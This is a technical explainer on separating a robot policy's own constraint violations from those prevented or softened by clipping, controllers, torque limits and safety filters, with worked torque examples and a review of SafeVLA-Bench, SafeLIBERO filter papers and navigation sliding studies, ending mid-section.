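# Attributing constraint violations when controllers and safety filters change a robot policy's actions

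## What happens to a policy's action before it reaches the motors?

A robot policy is a learned model that maps observations, such as camera images and joint angles, to proposed actions. Engineers usually train one to imitate recorded demonstrations, or they use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries actions and training makes those that receive a high numerical reward more likely. A vision-language-action (VLA) policy is a recent type that maps camera images and a written instruction to actions.

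Policies rarely drive the motors directly. Their actions first pass through a stack of controllers, limiters and checks that can rescale them, limit them, convert them into torque or discard them. A robot's clean safety record may therefore be due to its policy, the stack or both. Attributing constraint violations means separating the violations the policy would have caused from those the whole robot did cause. Anyone who moves a policy to a different robot, retunes a controller or cites a clean record as evidence about the policy needs to make this distinction.

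### Terms and notation

The letter s stands for the state of the robot and its surroundings, π for the policy, and a for the raw action, which the policy proposes before any layer changes it. The executed action, ã, is the action or motor command that reaches the robot after all layers. A subscript t marks the time step when needed. In a stack of n layers, a⁽ᵏ⁾ is the action after the first k layers, so a⁽⁰⁾ = a and a⁽ⁿ⁾ = ã.

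A protective layer is any stage after the policy that can prevent a violation, whether or not someone built it for safety. An intervention is a step at which such a layer changes the action it receives. The correction size is the distance between the actions before and after the change, ‖a⁽ᵏ⁾ − a⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾‖, and both must be in the same units. If the policy proposes centimetres of hand movement and the motors receive newton-metres of torque, one has to apply the same conversion to the original and altered actions before comparing them.

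A constraint is a stated limit on the state or on a command: no collision, say, or no contact force above 50 newtons (N). Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, a review of the field, collect the forbidden states in a failure set F. A robot violates the constraint when its state enters F. Cost is the number an evaluation adds up for violations during an episode, in the simplest case one point per offending step:

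cₜ = 1 if sₜ₊₁ ∈ F, otherwise 0

C = c₀ + c₁ + c₂ + …

Costs can also be graded by severity. *Source code for isaaclab.envs.mdp.rewards*, from Isaac Lab, NVIDIA's framework for training robots in simulation, has both versions for contact force. One function counts the contacts above a threshold, and the other sums the force above it. With a threshold of 50 N, a push of 70 N adds 1 under the first and 20 under the second, before any weighting. Both functions read the simulated contact sensor, so they measure the effects of ã and add nothing for a dangerous raw action that some layer caught.

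A robot can be outside F and still be unsafe. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a drone that hasn't hit anything but is flying at an obstacle too fast to avoid it. A safe set is a region from which the robot can stay out of F at all future times. A layer that guarantees safety has to act when the robot reaches the edge of that region, which may be well before a collision would occur.

### From policy output to torque

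Take an arm whose policy proposes small displacements of the hand, and suppose that the first coordinate of a, forward movement, is 1.6.

Scaling and clipping come first. Policies generally output numbers of about unit size, and a wrapper converts these into physical quantities. The simulation toolkit robosuite clips each coordinate to an allowed input range and then rescales it. In one of its example configurations, inputs run from −1 to 1 and correspond to at most 5 cm of travel, so an output of 1.6 is clipped to 1 and becomes 5 cm instead of 8 cm. The action settings of mujocolab scale the output, add an offset and then optionally clip, so the limit applies to the physical target instead of the network's output. Isaac Lab's *isaaclab.envs.mdp* also has a clip range for joint actions, but it is empty by default. Gymnasium, a widely used interface library for reinforcement learning, provides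 a wrapper that accepts any number and clips it to the environment's bounds. The signal to log at this stage is the network's raw output, because a logger placed after the wrapper would record 1 instead of 1.6.

The action then goes to the safety filter, if there is one, also called a shield or run time assurance. The filter checks each action against a safety condition and changes any that fail. With a shelf 3 cm ahead, it might shorten the 5 cm move to 2 cm or brake the arm. The useful signals at this stage are the action received, the action returned, the result of the check and, if the filter computes it, the margin by which the action passed or failed.

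The low-level controller then converts the target into motor torques in a fast loop. On research arms from Franka Robotics, this loop runs at 1 kHz, so each action from a policy running at 10 Hz spans 100 control cycles. The user can send torques directly or send a motion and let one of two internal controllers compute the torques. If the user specifies the motion as a path of the hand, the arm's software may alter it to avoid singularities, which are poses in which the hand cannot move in some direction. The arm reports its state every millisecond, and for these motions the report includes both the commanded signal and the altered, "desired" one, so logging the two records how the software changed the command.

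A rate limiter caps how much a command can change from one cycle to the next. For the Franka Research 3 arm, Franka Robotics' *Control Interface Specification and Robot Limits* gives a maximum torque rate of 1000 newton-metres (Nm) per second in every joint. That is 1 Nm per 1-millisecond cycle, so going from zero to 87 Nm, the most the strongest joints can deliver, takes at least 87 milliseconds. Franka's software library applies its limiter on the user's computer, so when the user sends a motion command, the limiter acts before the internal controller. The order of stages given here is therefore typical but not universal.

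Default settings also change between library versions. Franka's manual describes the rate limiter as running by default, but Franka Robotics disabled it by default in version 0.10.0 of the library, released in September 2022. Two laboratories with the same arm and policy can therefore run different protective layers without choosing to. For logging, the manual recommends comparing the last command sent with the values returned in the next state report. This comparison also reveals actions that no policy proposed, which the robot executes when network packets go missing. The arm's software then extrapolates from earlier commands and stops the motion only after 20 cycles without a packet.

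The torque limit then clips the commanded torque to each motor's permitted range. On this arm, the limit is 87 Nm for the first four joints and 12 Nm for the last three. In simulation, robosuite also clips torques to the actuator limits. The values to log are the torques before and after clipping.

The stop is the last stage before the motors. Franka Robotics distinguishes recommended conditions, which the arm meets by adjusting the executed trajectory, from necessary conditions, which include limits on joint position, velocity, acceleration and jerk. A command that breaks a necessary condition aborts the motion immediately. The arm also stops when its estimate of external force or torque passes a user-set threshold, or when it comes close to colliding with itself. Franka Robotics warns that these monitoring features do not conform to any safety norm or guarantee anything, and are meant to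 help researchers during development. A log should keep the error and the last commands before it, and should mark the episode as cut short, because a stopped robot accumulates no further constraint cost.

### Replacement, projection and masking

Safety filters differ in what they do to an action they reject. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, reviewed 47 publications on filters with hard guarantees and found three methods: replacement, projection and masking. All three need a safety function φ(s, a), which equals 1 if a check has verified action a as safe in state s, and 0 otherwise. The check can reject a safe action but never passes an unsafe one, provided that its model covers everything the real robot might do. An intervention therefore does not prove that the policy's original action was unsafe.

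Replacement swaps a rejected action for another one that depends on the state alone:

ã = a if φ(s, a) = 1, otherwise ã = ψ(s)

The function ψ can be a failsafe controller, for instance one that brakes, or a random draw from the verified actions. Projection instead looks for the nearest action that passes the check:

ã = the action â that minimises dist(a, â), subject to φ(s, â) = 1

Masking works earlier, inside the policy's own choice. For a policy that picks from a finite list, the filter sets the probability of every unverified action to zero and scales up the rest:

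π_masked(a | s) = φ(s, a) · π(a | s) / (sum of π(a′ | s) over all verified actions a′)

For continuous actions Krasowski and colleagues propose a linear map that squeezes the whole action range into the verified range.

Suppose the action is one number between −1 and 1, the verified range is −0.4 to 0.4, and the policy proposes 0.9. Replacement with a braking action gives 0, projection gives 0.4, and the linear mask gives 0.36. If the policy instead proposes 0.3, which is already within the verified range, replacement and projection leave it unchanged, but the mask reduces it to 0.12.

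Correction size therefore means something different under each method. Under projection, it measures how far the proposed action was from the verified range. Under replacement, it depends as much on the fallback as on the proposal. The continuous mask also shifts acceptable actions, so a non-zero correction doesn't show that the policy proposed anything wrong. The discrete mask leaves no rejected action to log, and the nearest equivalent is the probability the policy would have assigned to the forbidden actions without the mask. This last problem mostly doesn't arise for robot arms, since none of the reviewed publications applied masking to robotic manipulation. The methods also differ in how often they intervene, which matters when interpreting intervention logs.

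Krasowski and colleagues list several options for what training code can store for the policy to learn from: the raw action, the raw action with a penalty for triggering the filter, the executed action, or two records side by side. If a team stores only the executed action ã, nobody can later recover from that dataset what the policy proposed, because distinct unsafe proposals can map to the same executed action. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, describe this overlap as a problem for learning, where it blurs the estimated value of each action, but it is equally a problem for attribution.

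### How a filter checks an action

Hsu and colleagues divide a safety filter's work into monitoring and intervention, often with a fallback strategy that informs both. Three filter designs are common in this literature.

A control barrier function is a function h(s) that is zero or positive everywhere in a safe set. The filter permits only actions under which h falls slowly enough, and ever more slowly as h approaches zero:

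rate of change of h ≥ −α(h)

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Consider a robot rolling toward a wall at speed v, with h as the distance left and α(h) = 2h per second. The rate of change of h is −v, so the condition becomes v ≤ 2h. At 10 cm from the wall the robot may do 0.2 metres per second, and a filter that receives a proposal of 0.5 passes on 0.2. For many robots the search for the closest permitted action is a small optimisation problem that a computer can solve at every control step. Finding a valid h in the first place is the hard part, and Hsu and colleagues report that existing methods scale badly to complex robots.

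At each step, a predictive filter uses a model of the robot to search for a short sequence of actions that starts as close as possible to the policy's proposed action, keeps the predicted states out of F and ends in a region known to be safe. The robot executes the first action, and the filter plans again. If the filter finds no such sequence, the robot follows the rest of an earlier plan.

The third design switches to a backup controller. In its basic form, which Hsu and colleagues describe as model predictive shielding, the filter simulates the proposed action followed by the backup controller, for example one that brings the robot to rest. If the simulation ends in a known safe region, the proposed action goes through unchanged. Otherwise the backup takes over, which is safe because an earlier check already confirmed that the backup can reach a safe region from the current state. If a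 poor backup needs a lot of room to stop the robot, the filter has to intervene early and often, so the number of interventions depends on the quality of the backup as well as the policy.

Ideally, a filter would override only actions that would take the robot out of the largest possible safe set. According to Hsu and colleagues, computing that set exactly is feasible only for systems with up to about six continuous state variables. A seven-joint arm has fourteen, counting only its joint positions and velocities. Practical filters are therefore more restrictive than necessary or have weaker guarantees.

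Hard switching also produces jerky motion near the boundary. Cao and colleagues avoid this by blending the two actions, ã = (1 − λ(s)) · a + λ(s) · a_safe, where a_safe comes from a backup policy and the weight λ rises from 0 to 1 with the estimated risk. They tested the method on simulated control tasks and on a physical cart-pole, a cart that balances a rod. Blending complicates attribution because an intervention no longer has a clear beginning, and a count of altered steps can include many in which λ was tiny. An evaluator would have to log λ as well as a and a_safe.

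### A worked example: computed and applied torque

The torque limit is the easiest layer to study, because Isaac Lab already keeps both sides of it. Isaac Lab's *isaaclab.actuators* distinguishes implicit actuators, where the physics engine handles the motor control internally, from explicit ones, where a separate motor model calculates the torque. The basic explicit model uses a proportional-derivative (PD) law. Its torque grows with the distance between the joint and its target, plus a term for the difference in velocity:

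τ_computed = Kp · (q_des − q) + Kd · (q̇_des − q̇) + τ_ff

τ_applied = clip(τ_computed, −τ_max, τ_max)

Here q and q̇ are the joint's position and velocity, q_des and q̇_des are their desired values, Kp and Kd are the stiffness and damping gains, and τ_ff is an optional extra torque. The limit τ_max is the motor's maximum torque times the gear ratio. Isaac Lab stores the two results as computed_effort and applied_effort.

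NVIDIA's *Isaac Sim Core (Actuators)* gives a sample configuration for the first joint of a Franka arm, with Kp = 400, Kd = 40 and a maximum torque of 87 Nm. Suppose the joint is at rest at position 0, with a desired velocity of zero and no extra torque, and the policy's action sets the target position.

| Target (radians) | Computed torque (Nm) | Applied torque (Nm) | Difference (Nm) |
|---|---|---|---|
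| 0.2 | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 87 | 113 |
| 1.0 | 400 | 87 | 313 |

If the joint is at rest, any target more than 0.2175 radians (about 12 degrees) away saturates the motor. Beyond that distance, the applied torque at this step is the same whatever target the policy proposes, and only the computed torque distinguishes a moderate overreach from a gross one. If the joint is already turning toward the 0.5 radian target at 1 radian per second, damping subtracts 40 Nm, which reduces the computed torque to 160 Nm and its difference from the applied torque to 73 Nm.

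Isaac Lab also has a reward term for this quantity, applied_torque_limits. It sums |τ_applied − τ_computed| over the joints, and a training script can give the sum a negative weight. For the last two rows of the table, the term is 113 and 313. The more familiar penalty on squared torque, joint_torques_l2, uses the applied torque and is 7,569 for both rows, so at that step it does not penalize the larger overreach more than the smaller one.

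The stored pair does not always show what the physics engine applied. The reward term works only for explicit actuators, because with implicit ones the engine does not expose the torque it applied and Isaac Lab can at best approximate it. The engine has its own torque limit too. For explicit actuators, Isaac Lab sets this limit so high that it never acts, but the documentation allows a lower value as a safety measure. In that case, applied_effort would hold the torque from before the engine clipped it. The engine also brakes any joint that exceeds a separate velocity limit.

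The torque limit can also depend on the motor's speed. NVIDIA's *Newton Actuators* describes a newer, still experimental pipeline in which a target passes through an optional delay, a controller and any number of clamping stages. One of those stages models a motor that weakens with speed. With NVIDIA's sample values, the available torque is 100 Nm at standstill and 60 Nm at 5 radians per second, so a computed torque of 80 Nm would pass unchanged at standstill but be reduced to 60 Nm at the higher speed.

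A large difference between the two torques also doesn't prove that the command was dangerous, because the policy may have learned to set a distant target to get full torque from a joint. The difference measures only how much the limit changed the command. Determining whether the unlimited command would have broken a constraint requires predicting what the robot would have done.

### Layers that prevent violations by accident

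Only some of the stages exist for the sake of safety. The rest have other jobs and prevent violations as a side effect.

| Layer | Usual purpose | What it can also prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping of the policy's output | Keeps inputs in the controller's range | Sudden long movements |
| Safety filter | Safety | Only what its safety condition covers |
| Soft low-level controller | Tasks with a lot of contact | Excess contact force |
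| Rate limiter | Robustness against lost packets | Jerks and abrupt blows |
| Torque limit | Protects or imitates the motor | Excess force and acceleration |
| Automatic stop | Help during development and testing | Continued pushing after a collision |

Evaluations are most likely to miss the case of a soft controller. An impedance controller makes the hand move as if a spring connected it to its target, and engineers choose the stiffness to suit the job. *Task / Joint Space Controllers*, the documentation for a library of such controllers, recommends a stiff setting for accurate tracking and a compliant one for contact with objects, to keep the robot from breaking itself.

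Suppose a policy misjudges the height of a table and commands the hand to a point 5 cm below the surface. At the stiffness of 2000 N/m set in Franka's example code, the hand comes to rest against the table and presses down with roughly 2000 × 0.05 = 100 N. On a second robot with a stiffness of 200 N/m, the same command produces 10 N. If the force limit is 50 N, the first robot violates it and the second does not, although the policy's raw action was identical. No filter intervened on either robot, and the motors may not have reached their torque limits. The low-level controller operated as it does on every other step, so the log contains no corrected action. An evaluator who records only the safety filter's interventions would credit the policy for the second robot staying within the limit. If several layers could each have kept the force below 50 N, even a complete log does not establish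 which of them should get the credit.

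## How can a clean safety score hide what the policy tried to do?

Most safety scores for robots are computed from executed motion, meaning the forces, positions and torques that a simulator or sensor recorded. A policy can therefore propose a motion that would break a constraint and still finish the episode with a clean score. Suppose an arm is carrying a mug to a shelf, and its policy aims the hand too far left, straight at the shelf's upright post. The score can omit this mistake in four ways.

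The stack can make the violation impossible. If the evaluation counts joint torques above 90 Nm and the motor model clips every torque to 87 Nm, the count is zero for every policy, good or bad.

A layer such as a safety filter can prevent a violation that the policy's action would have caused. If the filter shortens a move so that the mug stops before reaching the post, the only trace of the policy's mistake is the difference between the raw action and the executed one.

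A compliant controller can reduce the contact force, as in the earlier example of the misjudged table. The mug still hits the post, but the force peaks at 40 N instead of 160 N, below a 50 N limit.

The filter can also turn the violation into another outcome. It may hold the hand 2 cm from the post while the policy keeps pushing left, until time runs out and the episode counts as a safe failure. Or it may steer the hand around the post while the unguarded elbow knocks over a glass. If the evaluation tracks only the post, that collision is missing from the results.

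An evaluator has to look for each kind of hidden violation in a different place. Comparing the scored threshold with the robot's own limits shows whether a violation was possible at all. To find violations that were prevented, the evaluator needs a log of both raw and executed actions. To find ones that the controller softened, the evaluator needs the controller's settings and the target it received. Violations that turned into stalls or timeouts are among the failed episodes.

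### Two policies with the same score

Suppose a robot hand moves in a straight line toward a glass 16 cm away. A projection filter limits each step to half the remaining distance. Policy A slows down on its own, always proposing a step of exactly half the remaining distance. Policy B proposes a 20 cm step every time.

| Step | Distance left (cm) | A proposes (cm) | B proposes (cm) | Executed for both (cm) |
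|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 8 | 20 | 8 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 20 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 20 | 2 |

The hand follows the same path under both policies and never touches the glass, so both have a cost of zero. Their contact forces and final positions are also equal, so no score that uses only executed motion can distinguish them. Their raw actions do differ. Each of B's proposals was longer than the distance left, and the filter corrected them by 12, 16 and 18 cm, while it never changed A's. On a robot without the filter, B would hit the glass on its first step.

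### What SafeVLA-Bench records

*SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined how often VLA policies break a safety constraint while completing a task. It used two existing simulated benchmarks, LIBERO (tabletop tasks for a Franka arm) and RoboCasa-365 (kitchen tasks for an arm on a mobile base), left the tasks unchanged and scored the recorded motion afterwards. Eighteen policies ran on LIBERO and nine on RoboCasa-365, for a total of 27 policy-benchmark entries from 24 distinct policies.

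The score uses eight families of constraints. Three of them limit contact force to 200 N: between the arm and furniture, between a held object and furniture, and across all contacts. The others limit how far the robot may shift an object that has no part in the task (5 mm), how far a held object may tilt (15 degrees) or slip (2 cm), the torque in any joint (87 Nm), and contact between parts of the arm (none). A set of rules switches off constraints that make no sense for a task, such as the tilt limit when the robot has to slide a wine bottle into a rack. For a constraint with an upper limit, the margin over an episode is

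ρ = threshold − largest value at any step

and the episode counts as safe if none of its margins is negative.

Policies with high success rates still had unsafe episodes. Fifteen LIBERO policies succeeded in more than 90% of episodes on average, but 18 to 28% of their episodes were unsafe. On RoboCasa-365, 38 to 56% of the successful episodes broke at least one constraint. The policy with the highest success rate there, 81.9%, ranked sixth of nine on safety.

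None of these figures depends on the raw action. The scoring program reads only poses, contact forces, torques and contact flags, so policies A and B above would get identical results, even though a team may store the actions for replay. Fan and colleagues added no safety filter, but each policy ran in the wrapper that its own authors had released, and the simulator's low-level controller turned the policy's actions into torque. The unsafe shares therefore describe each policy together with its wrapper and the controller.

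### A torque limit that no episode broke

The joint-torque constraint may be impossible to violate. At each step, the program reads the arm's joint torques from qfrc_actuator, a field in the MuJoCo physics simulator, and compares the largest absolute value with 87 Nm. The violation rate is 0.0% in all 81 combinations of policy and task suite, which together contain 22,500 episodes.

LIBERO runs on robosuite, which clips torques to the actuator limits. What this zero means depends on whether the field holds the torque before or after that clipping, which Fan and colleagues do not state. If it holds the clipped torque and the clipping limit is 87 Nm or lower, the constraint can never register a violation, because even a torque of exactly 87 Nm gives a margin of zero, which counts as safe. If it holds the torque before clipping, the zero is evidence that none of the 24 policies drove the controller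 to command more than 87 Nm.

The paper's sensitivity test does not show whether the torques were clipped. Raising the limit to 176 Nm changed no score, but relaxing a constraint that never registers a violation cannot change the score. According to the paper, torque never comes near the threshold. Taken literally, this is evidence against clipping at exactly 87 Nm, but it is consistent with either clipping at a lower value or a controller that never commands high torque. A histogram of the peak torques would help, since many episodes peaking at the same value would suggest clipping. The question remains open until someone publishes such a histogram or traces the field through robosuite's code.

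The single limit is also too loose for the arm's last three joints, which saturate at 12 Nm. On a physical robot, Fan and colleagues would take the torque from joint sensors or motor current, both of which measure what the motor delivered after every layer had acted. The measured torque would then almost never exceed a threshold equal to the motor's own limit, however extreme the policy's commands.

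The grasp-slip constraint never registered a violation on LIBERO either, and RoboCasa-365 lacks the signal for it. The constraint's definition may explain the lack of violations on LIBERO. The held object's height, relative to a baseline from before the lift, must not fall below −2 cm, and the program uses the same height to decide whether the robot has lifted the object. If the baseline is the object's resting height, an object that slides from 20 cm to 5 cm above the table while still in the gripper passes. In a small trial on a low-cost physical arm, where one of the paper's authors judged slips from video, the object slipped or fell in 6 of the 28 episodes in which the robot lifted it. That trial used a different policy and criterion, so the two rates are not comparable, but the absence of violations in simulation is still weak evidence of firm grasps. In practice, at most six of the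 eight constraint families distinguish between policies.

### How much a softer controller could change

Fan and colleagues did not vary the controller's stiffness, but their tests with other force limits give a rough idea of its effect. If a softer controller divided every contact force by 2.5 and changed nothing else, the result for each force constraint would be the same as keeping the original forces and raising the limit from 200 N to 500 N.

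| Force limit | Equivalent change in every force | Safe episodes, LIBERO | Safe episodes, RoboCasa-365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 N | Doubled | 60.9% | 26.3% |
| 200 N (default) | None | 78.1% | 49.1% |
| 500 N | Divided by 2.5 | 87.0% | 76.8% |

With the same policies and the same raw actions, the share of safe kitchen episodes would rise by almost 28 percentage points. The ranking of the policies could change too. At 500 N, the policy with the best safety rate was no longer the sole leader in any of the five task suites. Real controllers don't scale all forces alike, because the force of an impact also depends on speed and mass, and a softer arm would follow a different path after contact. The comparison still shows that these results are sensitive to the kind of change an engineer makes when tuning stiffness.

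The same paper also checks for inaction, because a policy that freezes breaks few constraints and could be rewarded for that when all episodes are scored. In 70 of the 81 combinations the robot touched something in every episode, and in the rest at most 7.2% of episodes passed without contact. Constraints were broken in 58% of failed episodes, compared with 22% of successful ones. No filter was restraining the robot, so the failed episodes did not conceal violations that a filter had prevented.

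Fan and colleagues define their safety rate as compliance with the applicable constraints and say that it does not certify physical safety. They do not claim to separate the policy from the controller, so the missing raw actions limit how others can use the benchmark but are not an error in it. One of their experiments does isolate the policy. It keeps the controller and the rest of the stack fixed, so any improvement comes from the policy's actions. They trained the VLA policy π0.5 on 607 pairs of successful episodes to prefer the safe way of doing the task. Each pair had the same starting state and contained one safe and one unsafe episode. Over three training runs, the share of safe episodes on one LIBERO suite rose from 85.0% to 90.8% on average.

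### Filters on SafeLIBERO

When a safety filter sits between the policy and the controller, the main concern is the violations it prevents. Most papers on filters for VLA policies use the same benchmark, SafeLIBERO. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built it in *VLSA* by adding everyday objects as obstacles to 16 LIBERO tasks, either close to the target or in the robot's path, for 1,600 episodes in total. Their filter, AEGIS, uses a vision-language model to identify the most critical obstacle, then fits one ellipsoid around it and another around the gripper. It then uses a control barrier function to find the permitted motion closest to the one the policy proposed.

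Three later filters extend this design. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes KNOWS, which reads the policy's internal attention to find out which object the policy is heading for, and treats all other objects as obstacles. Park, Zhang and colleagues also added obstacles that move during the episode. The filter in *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) uses a map of occupied space to guard the whole arm and any object it holds. The filter in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal and Raghunathan, 2026) covers the gripper, wrist and forearm with five ellipsoids and tracks the hazard as it moves.

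All four papers also test π0.5 on the same tasks without a filter. Each arrow in the table goes from the unfiltered result to the filtered one. The KNOWS figures are averages over the four task suites. The column for collision-free failures shows the share of collision-free episodes minus the share that were both collision-free and successful, where a paper's data are sufficient to calculate it.

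| Filter and setting | Collision-free episodes | Task success | Collision-free failures | Intervention rate | Correction sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS, static obstacles | 17.1% → 68.9% | 57.8% → 67.5% | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| KNOWS, moving obstacles | 23.8% → 73.1% | 69.4% → 69.1% | 2.4% → 17.4% | Not reported | Not reported |
| VLPSA, static obstacles | 23.1% → 91.2% | 49.1% → 55.5% | 4.8% → 39.1% | Not reported | Not reported |
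| Multi-link filter, six hazard conditions | 34.4% → 72.7% | 62.9% → 61.4% | 5.0% → 22.3% | About a quarter of steps | Not reported |

The unfiltered runs are the most informative part of these papers for understanding the policy. On the static benchmark, π0.5 alone collides in roughly 77 to 83% of episodes, and a reader who saw only the filtered results would not know this. Even in the unfiltered runs, the raw action did not go straight to the motors, because the simulator's controller still turned each hand movement into joint torques. Park and colleagues say they treat this controller as a black box.

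A filter that is switched on may also prevent few collisions. Park and colleagues tested a simple version that records the obstacle's position at the start of the episode and doesn't update it. With static obstacles, it cut collisions to about 21% of episodes, averaged over suites and difficulty levels. When the obstacles moved, the robot collided in 70.8% of episodes with the filter and 76.3% without it.

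Only Agarwal and Raghunathan give an intervention rate, which was about a quarter of control steps in every configuration of the policy they ran. They attribute this consistency to geometry, because the filter acts when the arm is near the hazard. None of the papers gives the distribution of correction sizes. This omission is odd, because these filters minimise the squared difference between the proposed motion and the permitted one, so the correction size is available at every step and storing it would take very little extra work.

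Measuring how much the filter changes the policy's actions would take more care for VLPSA. Wilkinson and colleagues join the policy's planned actions into a continuous path, and their filter computes joint velocities that follow it while avoiding obstacles. Because the policy plans hand positions, its output differs from the filter's even without obstacles. The meaningful comparison is between the joint velocity the filter commands and the one it would command without its safety constraints.

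### Collisions that became failures

The rate of collision-free failures shows how much of a filter's benefit comes from turning collisions into task failures. Under VLPSA, 91.2% of episodes had no collisions, but 39.1% of all episodes were collision-free failures. On the suite that varies the target object, the filter raised the share of clean successes from 20.8% to 38.2% but lowered the overall success rate from 49.5% to 39.0%. Wilkinson and colleagues report that many failures occur when the filter pushes the policy off its path and the policy then tries to pick up an object that the filter blocks it from touching. Others occur when the robot would need a long detour and the policy's immediate goal is unsafe. In both cases the policy keeps proposing unsafe motions, but the episode is scored as an avoided collision.

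Hu and colleagues noticed a related problem with AEGIS, which sometimes lifts the hand to heights that were rare in the policy's training data. The policy then behaves erratically and does not recover. The paper's results do not show how often this happens, because it reports collision avoidance and success separately. In its tests, 68.9% of episodes were collision-free and 67.5% were successful, so anywhere from 36.4% to 67.5% could have been both. When Wilkinson and colleagues reran AEGIS under their own protocol, 54.4% of episodes were both.

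Collisions can also move to a part of the robot that the filter does not cover. AEGIS and KNOWS guard only the gripper, and the papers on both acknowledge collisions by the rest of the arm. Agarwal and Raghunathan found that also guarding the wrist and forearm, with the same perception and controller, reduced collisions with static hazards from 31.3% to 25.2% of episodes. In the VLPSA experiments, ignoring the held object lowered the collision-free share from 91.2% to 76.7%. Paired episodes with and without the filter are needed to determine whether its detours caused the extra collisions or the policy would have caused them anyway, because these totals do not separate the two.

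The filters also differ in what they do when no permitted action exists. KNOWS stops the hand, which tends to turn a collision into a stall. The multi-link filter executes the policy's original action and logs the event, so any resulting collision stays in the score. The published collision rates do not separate these steps from the rest, and two filters that fail to find a permitted action equally often could have quite different safety scores.

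### The choice of collision test

The definition of a collision affects the policy's score as well as the filter's. The SafeLIBERO test that Agarwal and Raghunathan used flags an episode when the hazard moves by more than 1 mm, summed over the three axes, whether or not the robot touched it. Over their six conditions, this test flagged 65.6% of episodes without the filter and 27.3% with it. The simulator recorded contact between the robot and the hazard in 53.9% of episodes without the filter and 13.2% with it. The filter therefore removes 58% of collisions by the first measure and 76% by the second.

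Their results show softening too. In the static scenes, the median collision displaced the hazard by 147.7 mm under the policy alone, and by 32.5 mm among the collisions that remained under the multi-link filter. A yes-or-no test counts a collision of either size as one violation. They also tried the filter on a small physical arm. With the filter, the arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 episodes and completed 11 placements. Without it, the arm touched the hazard in 11 of 16 and completed 13. There were too few episodes for firm conclusions, but the results point in the same direction.

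Wilkinson and colleagues point out that MuJoCo detects contact between simplified shapes, which can be larger than the visible objects, so it may report a collision across a gap. They discarded such cases and kept those in which the visible shapes overlapped or the obstacle moved without any recorded contact. By this standard, 89% of the unfiltered policy's collisions were real, but only 41% of those under VLPSA were. A filter that lets the arm pass close to obstacles produces many near-contacts, so counting every contact MuJoCo reports penalises the filter more than the unfiltered policy. They also applied the 1 mm displacement test and found the same statistically clear differences between methods, so the new test alone is unlikely to have produced the advantage they report.

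These papers aim to show that a filter reduces collisions with an acceptable drop in task success, and comparison with unfiltered runs is good evidence for that. Hu and colleagues also prove that the gripper cannot hit the obstacle if perception is accurate and the ellipsoids fully enclose both. The theorem holds for any policy, including one that steers the gripper toward the obstacle at every step. Agarwal and Raghunathan state that delays and estimation errors break such assumptions in practice, and they present their collision reduction as an empirical result. None of the four papers claims that π0.5 became safer, and their filtered scores should not be used as evidence that it did.

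### Agents that slide along walls

The protective layer can also be part of the simulator. In *Successful but Unsafe*, Pham, Luong and Le (2026) studied agents that follow written directions through simulated buildings. They confirm that evaluations in this field commonly let agents slide, which means that when a forward step would hit a wall or a piece of furniture, the simulator moves the agent along the obstacle and the episode continues. Of the papers they surveyed that report standard results, only three state whether sliding was on.

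Six published agents ran 1,839 episodes twice, once with sliding and once with a setting that blocks the step and leaves the agent where it was. With sliding, 38.5 to 56.8% of the successful episodes included contact with an obstacle. Blocking lowered success rates by 11.7 to 36.1 percentage points. OmniNav, which did best with sliding, fell from 67.5% to 31.4%. Depending on the agent, 44 to 91% of the successes with contact became failures, compared with 11 to 42% of those without contact. Part of the published success rates therefore came from the simulator correcting bad steps, which the standard metrics did not record.

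Their collision flag differs from all the measures above, because it compares the command with what happened. If p is the agent's position, p* the position it commanded and p′ the position the simulator allowed, then

flag = 1 if ‖p′ − p‖² + 10⁻⁵ < ‖p* − p‖², otherwise 0

The flag thus marks an intervention in which the simulator shortened the step. Some evaluations use a cruder substitute that counts a collision only when a forward command produces less than 0.1 mm of movement. Suppose an agent commands 25 cm forward and slides 10 cm along a wall. Only the flag counts this as a collision, because the substitute ignores how far the agent tried to move. With sliding on, 77.7 to 87.6% of the episodes with flagged contact counted as clean under the substitute. For one agent, ETP-R1, the share of successes with contact was 41.7% by the flag and 6.4% by the substitute, in the same episodes.

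Pham and colleagues note that the flag does not measure force, speed or damage, and that it cannot detect people or objects missing from the simulator's map of walkable space. A flagged step may be a light brush against a door frame. These limits matter less for attribution than for judging harm, because the flag still identifies the steps at which the agent commanded a movement that the building's layout blocked.

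They also built a guard that rejects risky forward steps, turns the agent toward a clear direction, moves it forward and then hands control back. They report how much of the behaviour came from the guard, which most of the filter papers do not. With blocking on, the guard supplied 8.4 to 20.1% of the executed actions in the main benchmark, removed 62 to 98% of collision steps and raised success by 6.9 to 29.3 points. With sliding on, it supplied 4.0 to 9.1% of the actions and left success practically unchanged, while collision-free successes rose by 4.1 to 12.4 points. For the same agents, the guard therefore looks like a navigation aid with blocking on and purely a safety measure with sliding on.

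With the guard, OmniNav spent fewer steps in collision but made more separate contacts per episode (6.3, up from 3.4), because the guard broke long presses against a wall into several short ones. Across the agents, 49 to 62% of the remaining collision steps happened during the guard's own escape moves, when the robot hit boundaries that the depth camera could not see. A total that does not record which component chose each action would count these steps as the policy's, although the policy had not proposed them.

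## How do you count a violation that never happened?

A log of raw and executed actions shows where a filter changed the policy's action, but not what the robot would have done without the filter. An evaluator needs a prediction or a second run to find that out. The three common methods are to check a single step, branch off from the filtered episode, or repeat the whole episode without the filter. Their results are easy to confuse because each looks like a count of the violations the filter prevented, but they can differ by a factor of a hundred for the same episode.

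### One step, a branch or a whole episode

Let f(s, a) be the state that follows when the robot takes action a in state s. The function has to include every layer that stays in place, such as the low-level controller.

A one-step check tests the raw action at each state the filtered robot visits:

vₜ = 1 if f(sₜ, aₜ) ∈ F, otherwise 0

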